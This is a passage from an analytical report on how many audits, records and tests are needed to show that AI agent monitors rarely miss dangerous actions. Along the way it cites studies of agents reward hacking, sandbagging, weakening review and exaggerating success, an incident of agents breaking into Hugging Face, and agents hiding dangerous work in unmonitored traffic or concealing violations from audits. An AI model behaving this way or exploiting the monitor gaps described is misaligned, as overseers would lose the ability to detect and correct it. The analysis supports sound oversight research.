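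ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3 million

At 30 seconds each, that is 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person.

If an audit of this size finds no misses, the company can claim that the monitor misses at most one dangerous action per million actions, which is one a day for this fleet. To turn that into a miss rate, the company divides the misses by all dangerous actions, including those the monitor caught, which are in its log. With nine confirmed catches a day, the miss rate is at most 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Even after reading that many actions, the company could not quite show that the monitor meets the weakest safety integrity level.

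At a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, misses make up 1 in a billion of all actions, so the auditor has to read 3 billion actions without finding a miss to support that rate. The fleet takes 8.2 years to produce that many. For a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, it takes 82 years. The fleet would need the same time to produce enough dangerous actions to test that claim directly, since a random audit finds dangerous actions no faster than they occur.

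### Choosing what to read

An auditor can save work by reading mostly the actions that could do harm. In the snapshot of Codex traffic described earlier, 720 of 10,000 actions left the sandbox. If the fleet's traffic had the same split and the sandbox reliably prevented harm, every harmful miss would be among the 7.2% of actions that left it. The auditor would then need to read about 216,000 actions instead of 3 million. This shortcut is fairly safe because engineers can test the sandbox separately.

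Larger reductions in reading depend on judgement. Suppose an auditor picks out the riskiest 1% of approved actions, such as deletions and transfers to outside servers, and believes that they contain 90% of the misses. If that is right, misses make up about 1 in 11,000 of this group, and reading 33,300 of its actions, a ninetieth of the original number, gives a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

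The belief about the 90% matters most when the auditor finds nothing. Suppose the auditor also reads 33,300 actions from the other 99% and again finds no misses. The first sample puts an upper bound of 0.9 a day on misses in the risky group. The second puts an upper bound of 89 a day on misses elsewhere, because that group is much larger. With nine catches a day, 89 misses would be a miss rate of about 90%. Stratified sampling finds misses with relatively little reading, but it gives a low upper bound only if someone can justify leaving most actions almost unread.

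### Comparing two detectors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of a second catch carries marks. The same method, called *capture and recapture*, can estimate how many dangerous actions two detectors overlooked. If the first finds *a*, the second finds *b* and both find *c*, then the second found a share c/a of the first one's cases. Assuming that it found the same share of all cases, the total is

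N ≈ ab/c

Over ten days the fleet takes 100 dangerous actions. Suppose the monitor catches 90, a second detector working separately catches 60, and 54 are caught by both. The estimated total is 90 × 60/54, which is 100. Together the two detectors caught 96 different actions, so the estimate correctly includes the four that both missed.

People still have to check the second detector's alerts. If it wrongly flags 1 harmless action in 1,000, it raises about 10,000 false alarms over the ten days, and reviewers who read every alert will find 6 of the monitor's 10 misses. If they read actions at random instead, they would have to read about 6 million to find 6 misses, which is about 600 times as many. That factor is the detector's catch rate (60%) divided by its false alarm rate (0.1%).

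The method assumes that the detectors fail independently, which is doubtful for monitors. Suppose there are another 20 dangerous actions of a kind that neither detector can recognise. The three counts stay the same, so the estimated total is still 100 when the true total is 120. The calculation gives the monitor a miss rate of 10%, but the real rate is 25%.

A company's employees are a natural second detector, and AINews reports that OpenAI's monitor consistently outperformed employee reports. But monitors and employees are both most likely to notice conspicuous behaviour. If a monitor flags every case that employees report, the formula gives an estimate of zero missed cases, even though both may have missed less conspicuous ones.

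This method still needs a large number of cases. The monitor's estimated miss rate is the share of actions found by the second detector that the monitor missed, so each of those actions serves as a test case from live use. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, the second detector must find 29,956 such actions, and the monitor must have missed none of them. At six a day, that takes nearly 14 years.

### When the reviewer is wrong

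All of these calculations assume that whoever reads an action judges it correctly. Suppose that a reviewer wrongly clears 1% of dangerous actions. If those errors have nothing to do with the monitor's, the audit recognises 99% of the misses it reads, and dividing by 0.99 corrects the count. But an action that looks harmless to a monitor may well look harmless to a person too. At worst, the monitor misses exactly the actions that the reviewer would clear, and then an audit of any length finds nothing while the true miss rate is 1%. Without an assumption about how the errors overlap, the most that can be said is

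true miss rate ≤ measured miss rate + share of dangerous actions that the reviewer clears

This reviewer therefore can't support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, however much they read. A claim of 1 in 10,000 would need a reviewer who clears fewer than 1 dangerous action in 10,000, and proving that takes another 29,956 test cases with known correct labels.

The opposite error, condemning a harmless action, causes trouble sooner. If the reviewer makes it on 1 harmless action in 1,000, an audit of 3 million approved actions produces about 3,000 false finds and 3 real ones. Subtracting the expected 3,000 doesn't help unless the company knows the reviewer's error rate extremely well. If it knows the rate only to within 10%, there could be between 2,700 and 3,300 false finds. That uncertainty of 300 is 1 in 10,000 of the actions read, ten times the rate of all dangerous actions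 in the fleet, so the audit could not distinguish a good monitor from no monitor.

Second opinions can fix much of this. If another reviewer with the same error rate rereads the roughly 3,000 actions marked as bad, about 3 false finds remain, and a third reading removes nearly all of those. This works as long as the reviewers make different mistakes, but they may make the same mistake on an ambiguous command. Wrongly cleared actions take far more work to correct, because they are scattered among the other 3 million and someone would have to reread them all.

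### How well auditors do in practice

AI models can read far more than people can, and several studies have measured how well they judge what they read. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) had people label records of agents working on its test tasks for reward hacking, which means cheating to get a better score, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing poor work to hide an ability. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best AI monitors caught about 80% to 90% of the bad runs.

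Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same false alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* puts the share of reward hacking caught at about 98% and reports three false alarms for every two real catches. The sandbagging cases were mostly artificial. Researchers typically produced them by telling a model to sabotage its task and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning.

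The ratio of false alarms to catches depends on how common misbehaviour is. With a 98% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate, 3,000 to 2,000 corresponds to about 1 bad record in 30. At the fleet's rate of 1 in 100,000, the same auditor would raise about 5,100 false alarms for each catch. It would still be worth using, since reading only what it flags would cut the 3 million actions in the random audit to about 150,000. (These auditors judged whole runs, and their error rates on single actions may be different.)

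Hall and Thompson conclude that auditors like these are not yet suitable where almost every case matters, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. If an auditor flags a share F of all records, catches a share s of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of bad records is

(F − f) / (s − f)

If s is 98%, f is 5% and the auditor flags 7.8% of records, the estimate is that 3% of records are bad. If f is really 6%, the estimate drops to about 2%. An error of one percentage point is tolerable when the true rate is a few per cent, but it makes the estimate useless when the true rate is 1 in 100,000.

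Reviewers do worse on harder material. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested people and models on research records containing 33 sabotage mechanisms. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, given two audits per record, each identified 17 at least partly. Pooling all the human audits, three to six per record, also gave 17. Assuming that a reviewer wrongly clears only 1% of cases is far too optimistic for this kind of danger. Capture and recapture could also badly underestimate the total. If the people and a model found the same 17, the formula would estimate a total of 17 × 17/17 = 17, when there were 33.

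An AI auditor can also repeat the mistakes of the agent it is checking. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR's investigators used AI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, according to Hall and Thompson. An auditor that does this will tend to clear actions the agent had a plausible explanation for.

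Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that some violations are visible only when an auditor compares several records. An auditor who reads a random sample of single actions would miss these violations, even if they judged every action correctly.

Audits may also change the behaviour they are meant to count. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, show in an economic model that rare random audits can deter misconduct if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance what will be audited. But stronger auditing also makes the remaining violations better hidden. So if audits find fewer violations over time, the cause could be less misconduct or better concealment.

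### What a study of real sessions can count

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, is the most detailed published count of misbehaviour in ordinary coding work. It used a language model judge to search about 8,600 real sessions for agents that weakened review without permission or exaggerated their success. A second model then argued against each finding of a severe case and could overturn it. This protects against false positives, which matters when severe cases are rare, but it doesn't catch severe cases the judge missed. The researchers found lying by omission especially hard to spot, because finding it means checking the whole record for something that isn't there.

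The 1.9% of public sessions with severe weakening of review, mentioned earlier, comes to about 95 out of 4,990. Almost half of these came from one user, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules for the agent to break. In Transluce's own traffic the rate was 0.0% of 3,671 sessions, which could mean none or one after rounding. The upper bound on the true rate is about 1 in 1,200 if there were none and about 1 in 770 if there was one. The rate of misbehaviour can therefore differ more than tenfold between two groups of users, so a company can't use another company's rate to calculate its own monitor's miss rate.

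### Actions that never reach the monitor

An audit of approved actions also leaves out everything the monitor never received. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week pilot in July and August 2026. One employee each from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company, partly to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored.

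*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2% of traffic from internal use of Codex was eligible for monitoring. For agents that ran through another OpenAI interface, the Responses API, on models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. Between May and July, about 10% of the eligible Codex traffic probably went unmonitored because of a gap that OpenAI's staff had already identified and closed during the exercise. OpenAI was expanding the system at the time, so these figures describe its coverage in July, not its present coverage.

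If a share C of dangerous actions reaches a monitor with miss rate m, the share that gets through is

(1 − C) + Cm

With C at 99.2% and m at 1 in 10,000, this is 0.8% plus 0.01%, or about 1 in 123. Unmonitored traffic contributes 80 times as much as the monitor's misses. The table applies METR's estimates to the example fleet, with its 3,650 dangerous actions a year, and assumes that dangerous actions are as common in unmonitored traffic as in monitored traffic.

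| Share of actions monitored | Harms a year from unmonitored actions | Harms a year missed by the monitor, at 1 in 10,000 | Overall share that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.2% | 29 | 0.36 | 1 in 123 |
| 94% | 219 | 0.34 | 1 in 17 |
| 89.3% (99.2% eligible, a tenth of it unmonitored) | 391 | 0.33 | 1 in 9 |
| 75% | 913 | 0.27 | 1 in 4 |

The assumption could be wrong in either direction. Unmonitored traffic might consist mostly of harmless jobs, but for the missing 0.8% to add less than 1 in 10,000, its actions would have to be dangerous only about an eightieth as often as the rest. An agent that wanted to avoid the monitor would make unmonitored traffic more dangerous by doing its dangerous work there.

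Coverage is much easier to measure than misses, because it requires checking only whether each request reached the monitor, not whether the request was dangerous. METR recommends that developers keep an account of all the work their models do and check it against the monitor's log. If 29,956 requests chosen at random from the account all appear in the log, then fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests went unmonitored, at 95% confidence. A computer could check that sample in minutes, or could check every request. Either result is valid only if the account is complete.

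### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can do almost none of this work, because they can't see the approved actions or the accounts. Apollo Research wants independent evaluators to work inside AI developers and test the developers' safety claims. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the general design, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims and report publicly. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) applies this design to monitors and proposes six claims to test. Three of them are that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its models internally, that they would detect a model operating outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. The last is an open question because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. The proposal covers whether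 anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor and whether the company would disclose the incident properly, but not sandboxes or blocking. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

Breaking the case into claims is useful because the claims need very different evidence. Evaluators with access to the logs could check coverage to 1 in 10,000 within a short visit. Establishing detection takes much longer. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. In a quarter, the example fleet takes about 90 million actions, of which about 912 are dangerous. If evaluators read all 90 million, judged them all correctly and found no misses, their report could support a miss rate of about 1 in 305.

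## Arguing from a record of safe operation

A developer whose monitor is already in service may cite its record instead of running 300,000 tests. Engineers call a component *proven in use* when the evidence for its reliability is past operation. Annex D of IEC 61508 Part 7, which lists 300,000 failure-free demands for level 4, also covers this argument for existing software. According to the IEC (2000), operating experience can supplement or replace statistical testing, and a supplier may add together the experience of several sites.

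The formulas are the ones for failure-free tests. A protection system that has handled *n* real demands without a failure gets the same upper confidence bound as one that has passed *n* representative tests. For software in continuous use, hours take the place of demands. If failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of *t* hours without one is e^(−λt). Setting this to 0.05 gives the bound

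λ = −ln 0.05 / t ≈ 3/t

The IEC annex and Ladkin and Littlewood derive different tables from this. The annex requires enough hours to reach the strict end of each level's band, while Ladkin and Littlewood require only enough to get inside the band, which is a tenth as many.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours, IEC, 95% | Failure-free hours, IEC, 99% | Failure-free hours, Ladkin and Littlewood, 95% |
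|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 300,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 million | 46 million | 3 million |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million | 460 million | 30 million |
| 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 300 million |

One copy running day and night would need 34 years to reach even the smallest number of hours in the table, so suppliers have to add up hours from many installations. The IEC allows this if the software version is identical, the operational profile is similar, the supplier has an effective system for reporting failures, and the statistical assumptions hold. These conditions can exclude most of a record. In one of the annex's examples, a program has run at least 7.5 million times over several years, but the analysts estimate that only one run in 100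 meets the conditions, so they count 75,000. Under the formula for demands, counting only those runs would weaken the bound from 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 25,000.

### A client with 100 million hours

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a common request to assessors, in which a client wants to run a level 3 safety function on an existing real-time operating system (software that shares a computer among tasks with strict deadlines). The client has detailed logs of about 100 million hours in which the function never failed. That is over three times as many hours as Ladkin and Littlewood's table requires, but only a third of what the IEC's table requires.

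The calculation assumes that the system's chance of failing in the next moment is always the same, whatever has happened before. Ladkin shows how an operating system breaks this assumption. Once an error has made a crash inevitable within the next few microseconds, the chance of failing in that time is 100%. Just after start-up the chance is close to zero, since a system that failed that early would be unusable.

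The client could instead treat everything from start-up to shut-down as a single run. Failures in successive runs are then plausibly independent. But the input to a run is now everything the system received while it was on, including the timing, and such a long sequence will almost never occur twice. The client would have to show that future sequences will follow the same distribution as the logged ones, and Ladkin and Littlewood see no practical way to show this. The independence of the runs is also doubtful, because data from one run can survive into the next. Linux, for example, deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to supply its random-number generator with a starting value.

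They conclude that a record supports a claimed failure rate only if

- the software starts each run in a known state and its output depends only on its input
- the mix of inputs in the new use is identical to the mix in the record
- the supplier has detected every failure, including any that another failure hid
- runs are independent, and the chance of failure stays constant
- nothing in the surroundings that nobody recorded affects the result.

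The last condition is easy to overlook. The developer of one moderately critical program had tried to rule out any dependence on GPS signals and assured the assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Years of records from places with good reception would not have revealed the problem.

### Objections to the guidance, and the case for records

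Annex D recommends its method particularly for operating systems, which are close to the worst case for it. In a 2016 talk on work with Littlewood, Ladkin called that recommendation "woefully misleading" and complained that the annex confuses the model for demands with the model for hours and had not changed since 1997. In a draft textbook, Ladkin (2017) judges the annex as a whole "not very useful". Ladkin argues that its conditions on versions and inputs rule out most software, and that nobody can relax them slightly in return for slightly less confidence, because software contains many points where a small change in the input produces completely different behaviour. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because one input took values that earlier experience with the software had not included.

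Ladkin is right about new kinds of input but goes too far in refusing to relax any condition. A long record of safe operation can still support a safety claim if familiar kinds of demand become somewhat more common.

Many aerospace engineers avoid such statistics. They object that sufficiently precise records mostly don't exist, that the assumptions are too exact to be practical, and that the method is easy to misuse. Ladkin accepts all three objections but still defends the use of records, with the example of passengers about to ride a lift in a mine shaft. In one version, the engineer tells them that the software controlling the safety system has worked for fifteen years without a failure. In the other, the engineer says that the old software never failed either, but the company rewrote all of it because it lacked the paperwork the standard now demands. The new software is perfectly documented,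 but this is its first trip. Most passengers would reasonably prefer the old software. Many companies own equipment with an excellent history but documentation that falls short of modern requirements.

The IEC has since limited what a record can support. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a technical specification on reusing software, covers proven-in-use claims only for levels 1 and 2. For rare demands, level 2 covers failure probabilities no lower than 1 in 1,000, so the specification covers neither target for AI monitors. The IEC's 2025 draft of a new edition of IEC 61508-7 also includes a new Annex D, with separate parts on the conditions a record must meet and on examples of difficulties. Voting on that edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, which still lists it as in development.

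Better wording may not settle the matter. Jones (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, quotes another engineer as saying that nearly everyone finds Annex D insufficient but people disagree about what to add. Jones replies that more guidance is of little use while researchers collect so little data on how software fails.

### An AI monitor's record

A careless developer could easily repeat the client's mistake with an AI monitor. The example fleet takes a million actions a day, so its monitor checks 299,572 actions in about seven hours. If those hours passed without incident, the developer could present them as evidence for a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, although only about three of the actions were dangerous. The company should count only the demands, which are the dangerous actions, and it can find most of them only by reviewing the blocked actions and setting aside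 the false alarms.

If the conversation so far counts as part of the demand, a monitor that judges each command afresh meets the condition on memory better than an operating system does. Ladkin and Littlewood similarly count a temperature controller's whole series of readings as a single input. However, five attempts by an agent at the same blocked command are not five independent demands. Thousands of agents running on the same model will also tend to make the same mistakes, so the record is weaker evidence than the same number of independent demands would be.

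The condition on detecting failures is much harder to meet, since a missed action looks like any other approval in the log. Suppose people eventually notice a share *d* of all misses. A record of *N* demands with no noticed miss then gives

miss rate ≤ 3 / (d × N)

If people notice one miss in ten, the company needs ten times as many demands to support the same claim. If it doesn't know *d*, it can't calculate a bound.

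The remaining conditions are that the software and its inputs stay the same. Auto mode ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026, and Anthropic had changed the classifier by August, so that version lasted five months at most. The agents change too, and a new agent may attempt different things. The next table shows the lowest miss rate that a record could support if the company restarts the count at every change. It assumes, as before, that a session contains 100 actions and that 1 action in 100,000 is dangerous. It also assumes that the demands are independent, that they all reach the monitor, that the monitor misses none, and that somebody would have noticed a miss.

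| Sessions a day | Demands in 30 days | Upper bound | Demands in 150 days | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (the example fleet) | 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 million | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10 million | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 million | 1 in 500,000 |

A company with a million sessions a day would meet enough dangerous actions in a month to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000, so the number of dangerous actions is not the main obstacle for the largest developers. But if the company replaces the monitor every 30 days, it finishes collecting the record just as the monitor it describes is retired. To use the evidence, the company has to keep running the same version for longer, which delays improvements.

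Changes to the agent shorten the available time further. If a company changes the monitor every 150 days on average and the agent every 60, at unrelated times, a given pair of monitor and agent lasts about 43 days. At a million sessions a day, that is long enough to support a failure rate below about 1 in 14,000. Safer agents also make the record grow more slowly. If only 1 action in 10 million is dangerous, every number of demands in the table falls by a factor of 100, and a month of operation at a million sessions a day can show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

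All this describes a monitor that misses nothing. A monitor that misses 4% of dangerous actions, which is at the low end of most published results, would let through about 1,200 out of 30,000. If its record looks clean, that is most likely because nobody noticed the misses.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the best-known record of this kind. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the US research organisation RAND asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The formula gives

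3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death, at 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed about twelve and a half years. The calculation became a standard argument that nobody could prove these cars safe by driving them.

By June 2026, Waymo had come close to that distance or passed it. Its analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles up to that month and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (November 2026). Injury crashes are common enough that a record this long contains many of them, so the comparison doesn't depend on a failure-free run. If the human drivers faced similar conditions, the comparison is strong evidence that the cars injured fewer people on those roads than human drivers would have.

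The same miles are much weaker evidence about deaths. At the 2016 rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. A record with no deaths over that distance would roughly meet Kalra and Paddock's requirement, but a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even if the cars' true rate of fatal crashes were also 82% below the human rate, there would be a 41% chance of at least one death in 270 million miles. A fleet much safer than human drivers could therefore easily fail the test.

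A record of injuries also leaves out errors that happen to hurt nobody. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted, so those errors do not appear in its injury figures.

Updates also complicate the record. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that a constant-rate model like the RAND calculation may suit an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions, but Waymo's cars have changed repeatedly. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted reliability growth models to human drivers' take-overs during 51 months of Waymo's earlier road tests, because the company kept updating the software. The 2020 paper warns against using trends in take-overs to support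 safety claims.

The 82% is therefore an average over many versions. Fortune reports more than half a million rides a week. If a ride averages five miles, the fleet drives 2.5 million miles a week, and one version would need over two years to reach 275 million. If Waymo updated the software every six weeks, each version would drive only about 15 million miles. Using the full record to judge the current version assumes that the updates did no harm overall. That may well be true, but the total mileage is not evidence for it.

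Even so, the cars have two advantages over AI monitors. An injury crash is hard to overlook, while an action that a monitor misses may leave no trace. The safety claim for the cars is also about harm per mile, which is what passengers and pedestrians care about, but harm per action is a poor measure of a monitor.

### Carrying confidence across an update

The strict rule is to restart the count of failure-free hours after every change. *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) uses an invented example to show both why the rule exists and how much evidence it can discard. A supplier has half a million failure-free hours on a temperature sensor, more than the 300,000 that level 1 requires. The maker of some minor chips in the sensor replaces them with a compatible model, and the supplier shows to everyone's satisfaction that the new chips behave the same way. The next customer's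 plant reaches extreme temperatures every day, whereas earlier plants rarely did. The new chips report errors more often in those conditions, sometimes four at once, and the software's error log overflows. The sensor now fails every two weeks, although level 1 allows about one failure in eleven years.

The supplier repairs the log, but the earlier record applies only to the old version, so the count of hours restarts. A year later, a hundred sensors have run for another half a million hours in total. A customer then asks for level 2, which needs 3 million. The supplier has to turn down the order, and it goes to a competitor with far poorer records that documented its development in the approved way. A strict rule for records can therefore favour companies that keep none, because they can qualify through their development documents instead.

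The supplier could still use some of its record, because it had kept the logging separate from the part that processes temperatures and could argue that the processing part had not changed. A monitor's developer could make the same argument for the monitor's fixed rules when only the classifier changes, but not for any part of the classifier itself, because retraining may alter its response to any command. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that data from earlier versions probably cannot support a reliability claim for machine-learned components, since nobody can explain how the models work well enough to say what an update did not change.

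Other researchers try to keep part of the old evidence by assuming that the change made failure no more likely. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) studies a self-driving car that stays in one city while the season changes. The assessor states their confidence that the chance of failure per situation is no greater than before. Conservative Bayesian inference then combines the evidence from both periods, so less new driving is needed. The 2020 paper on operational testing uses a similar method for new software versions.

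A simple inequality shows how much depends on the assessor's confidence. The new version's miss rate can exceed some limit only if the old version's did or if the update made the monitor worse, so

P(new rate above the limit) ≤ P(old rate above the limit) + P(update made it worse)

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old monitor's miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, and 99% confident about each update. After one update, the guaranteed confidence is 94%. After twelve monthly updates, it is 83%, unless the company collects new evidence.

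For an AI monitor, 99% is a demanding requirement. Anthropic's revision of auto mode improved it overall, but the new version missed about 2% of Apollo's hidden attacks that the old one had caught. If a monitor with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 stopped catching 2% of what it used to catch, its miss rate would rise to about 1 in 50, even if the update fixed every earlier miss. Apollo's attacks were unusually hard, so the loss on ordinary demands may be much smaller, but it would have to be hundreds of times smaller for the monitor to meet a target of 1 in 10,000.

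A short test of the new version protects only against a large increase in the miss rate. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the updated monitor still misses 1 in 100,000 dangerous actions, and sees a 10% chance that the update broke something. If a broken version would miss 1 in 100, passing 1,000 tests makes the chance that the monitor is broken negligible. If a broken version would miss 2 in 10,000, it would pass the same test 82% of the time, and the assessor's doubt would fall only from 10% to about 8%. That version misses twice as many dangerous actions as the looser target allows, and ruling it out would take thousands more tests.

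Replaying old cases may help more. A company can save every dangerous action that the old monitor caught, with the full conversation, and show them all to the new version. If the new version blocks all *N* of them, then at 95% confidence

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + 3/N

This method suits monitors better than cars, because only the monitor's decision on the saved case matters, whereas other drivers would have reacted to a car that behaved differently. The example fleet has at most 3,650 catches a year, so the new version could still be worse by up to 1 in 1,200. A company with a million sessions a day would have up to 365,000 catches a year, which could reduce that margin to about 1 in 120,000. The method assumes that the agents still attempt the same mix of actions and that the developer did not use the saved cases to build the new version. It does not measure what the old monitor missed,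 so the company still needs separate evidence for the old miss rate.

Salako and Muhammad mention two more approaches. One combines the record of operation before the change with some prior confidence that the software has no faults. Nobody can credibly claim such confidence for a language model. The other, *confidence bootstrapping*, starts with a small deployment and expands it as the clean record grows, using cautious predictions to limit the risk at each stage.

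The flat prior described earlier gives a rough idea of how slowly such a deployment would grow. After 30,000 failure-free tests, a company that accepts a 10% chance of a miss in each stage could allow about 3,300 demands in the next stage and, if no miss occurs, about 3,700 in the one after that. If it continued without a miss, it would reach a total of 300,000 after 22 stages. Under the same prior, the chance of that is only about 10%.

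Someone also has to decide what happens when a stage goes wrong. Martyn (2013) proposed on a mailing list for safety engineers (*Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*) that an assessor certify after every failure or change whether the safety case still holds. If it doesn't, the owner would have to make the system safe by other means or withdraw it from service, and so would bear the risk that the claim was wrong.

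Software companies often release updates in stages, starting with a small share of users. Releasing a monitor this way quickly reveals a rise in false alarms, because 1% of the example fleet still takes 10,000 actions a day. But that 1% produces one dangerous action every ten days, so a new version could run there for three months and be tested on only nine dangerous actions.

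## Combining several monitors

If nobody can show that one monitor misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous actions, a company might try using two. Suppose monitors A and B each miss 1 in 100, and the system blocks an action if either monitor flags it. A dangerous action then gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 1 in 10,000 dangerous actions (0.01 × 0.01), and a few hundred tests of each monitor could support that figure.

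Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, warn against multiplying failure rates in this way, because some demands are harder than others. Let a(x) be the chance that A misses a particular demand x, and b(x) the chance that B misses it. If any randomness in one monitor's answer is unrelated to the randomness in the other's, both miss that demand with probability a(x) × b(x). Averaging over the demands in real use gives

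joint miss rate = p_A × p_B + Cov(a, b)

Here p_A and p_B are the two monitors' overall miss rates. The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive when demands that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B.

Suppose 1 demand in 200 is of a hard kind that both monitors always miss, and each also misses 1 in 200 of the others, independently. Each monitor's overall miss rate is still almost exactly 1 in 100. The joint miss rate is

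0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005² = 0.005025

or about 1 in 199. The covariance accounts for 98% of it. A third monitor with the same blind spot would barely change the result, and no number of them could bring it below 1 in 200. A much weaker connection also matters. If the correlation between the two monitors' misses is only 0.01, the joint miss rate is about 1 in 5,000, twice what multiplication predicts.

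The covariance can also be zero or negative. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, point out that it is zero if one component is equally likely to fail on every demand, even if the other is not. A monitor that failed only through random outages would meet this condition. The covariance is negative only if each monitor tends to do well on the cases where the other does badly. Anthropic hopes for something like this from combining auto mode, which judges actions without seeing the agent's explanations, with a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. An agent that hides its intentions may still issue a command that breaks a block rule, and one whose commands look harmless may reveal its intentions in its reasoning. This is a good reason to expect the two monitors to miss fewer of the same cases, but Anthropic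 gives no joint miss rate for such a pair.

Bishop and colleagues also show how to calculate the worst case when the failure rate for each kind of demand is known for only one component. For example, suppose monitor A misses 8% of data leaks, which make up a tenth of demands, and 0.2% of other demands. Monitor B misses 1% of demands overall, but nobody knows which ones. At worst, all of B's misses are leaks, and both monitors miss 0.01 × 0.08 of demands, or 1 in 1,250. This assumes that A has the same 8% chance of missing each leak. If A always misses the same 8% of leaks, B might miss those too, and the bound goes back to about 1 in 100.

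### Who has to object

The calculation so far assumes that a single objection blocks an action. A company could instead require both monitors to object, which would reduce false alarms but increase misses. The table shows the possible range for two monitors that each have a 1% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate, with the figure for independent errors in brackets.

| Rule | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
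|---|---|---|
| Block if either objects | 0% to 1% (0.01%) | 1% to 2% (1.99%) |
| Block only if both object | 1% to 2% (1.99%) | 0% to 1% (0.01%) |

Auto mode's classifier needs both of its passes to object, because its reasoning pass sees only what the quick pass has flagged. In March 2026 Anthropic published figures for the quick pass alone and for the two together:

| | False alarms on ordinary traffic | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 generated data leaks |
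|---|---|---|---|
| Quick pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning pass removed 95% of the false alarms. It also let through about 11% of the real overeager actions that the quick pass had flagged, and 4% of the generated leaks. At these rates, the example fleet's false alarms would fall from 85,000 a day to 4,000, while its missed dangerous actions would rise from about 240 a year to 620. Adding this layer made the system less safe, though the trade is understandable because few users would put up with 85,000 false alarms a day.

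The 6.6% is puzzling because three misses out of 52 cases would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic doesn't explain the figure, though an average over repeated runs could produce it. Any change must still be an increase, because a pass that can only release flagged actions can't reduce the number of misses.

These figures don't measure how well the two passes would work if either could block an action alone. The reasoning pass never saw the actions that the quick pass allowed, so nobody knows how many of them it would have caught. There is reason to expect the passes' verdicts to overlap a lot, because they read identical input apart from the final instruction.

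### Programs written separately

Engineers have tried for decades to get independent failures by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. The best-known test of this idea is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version.

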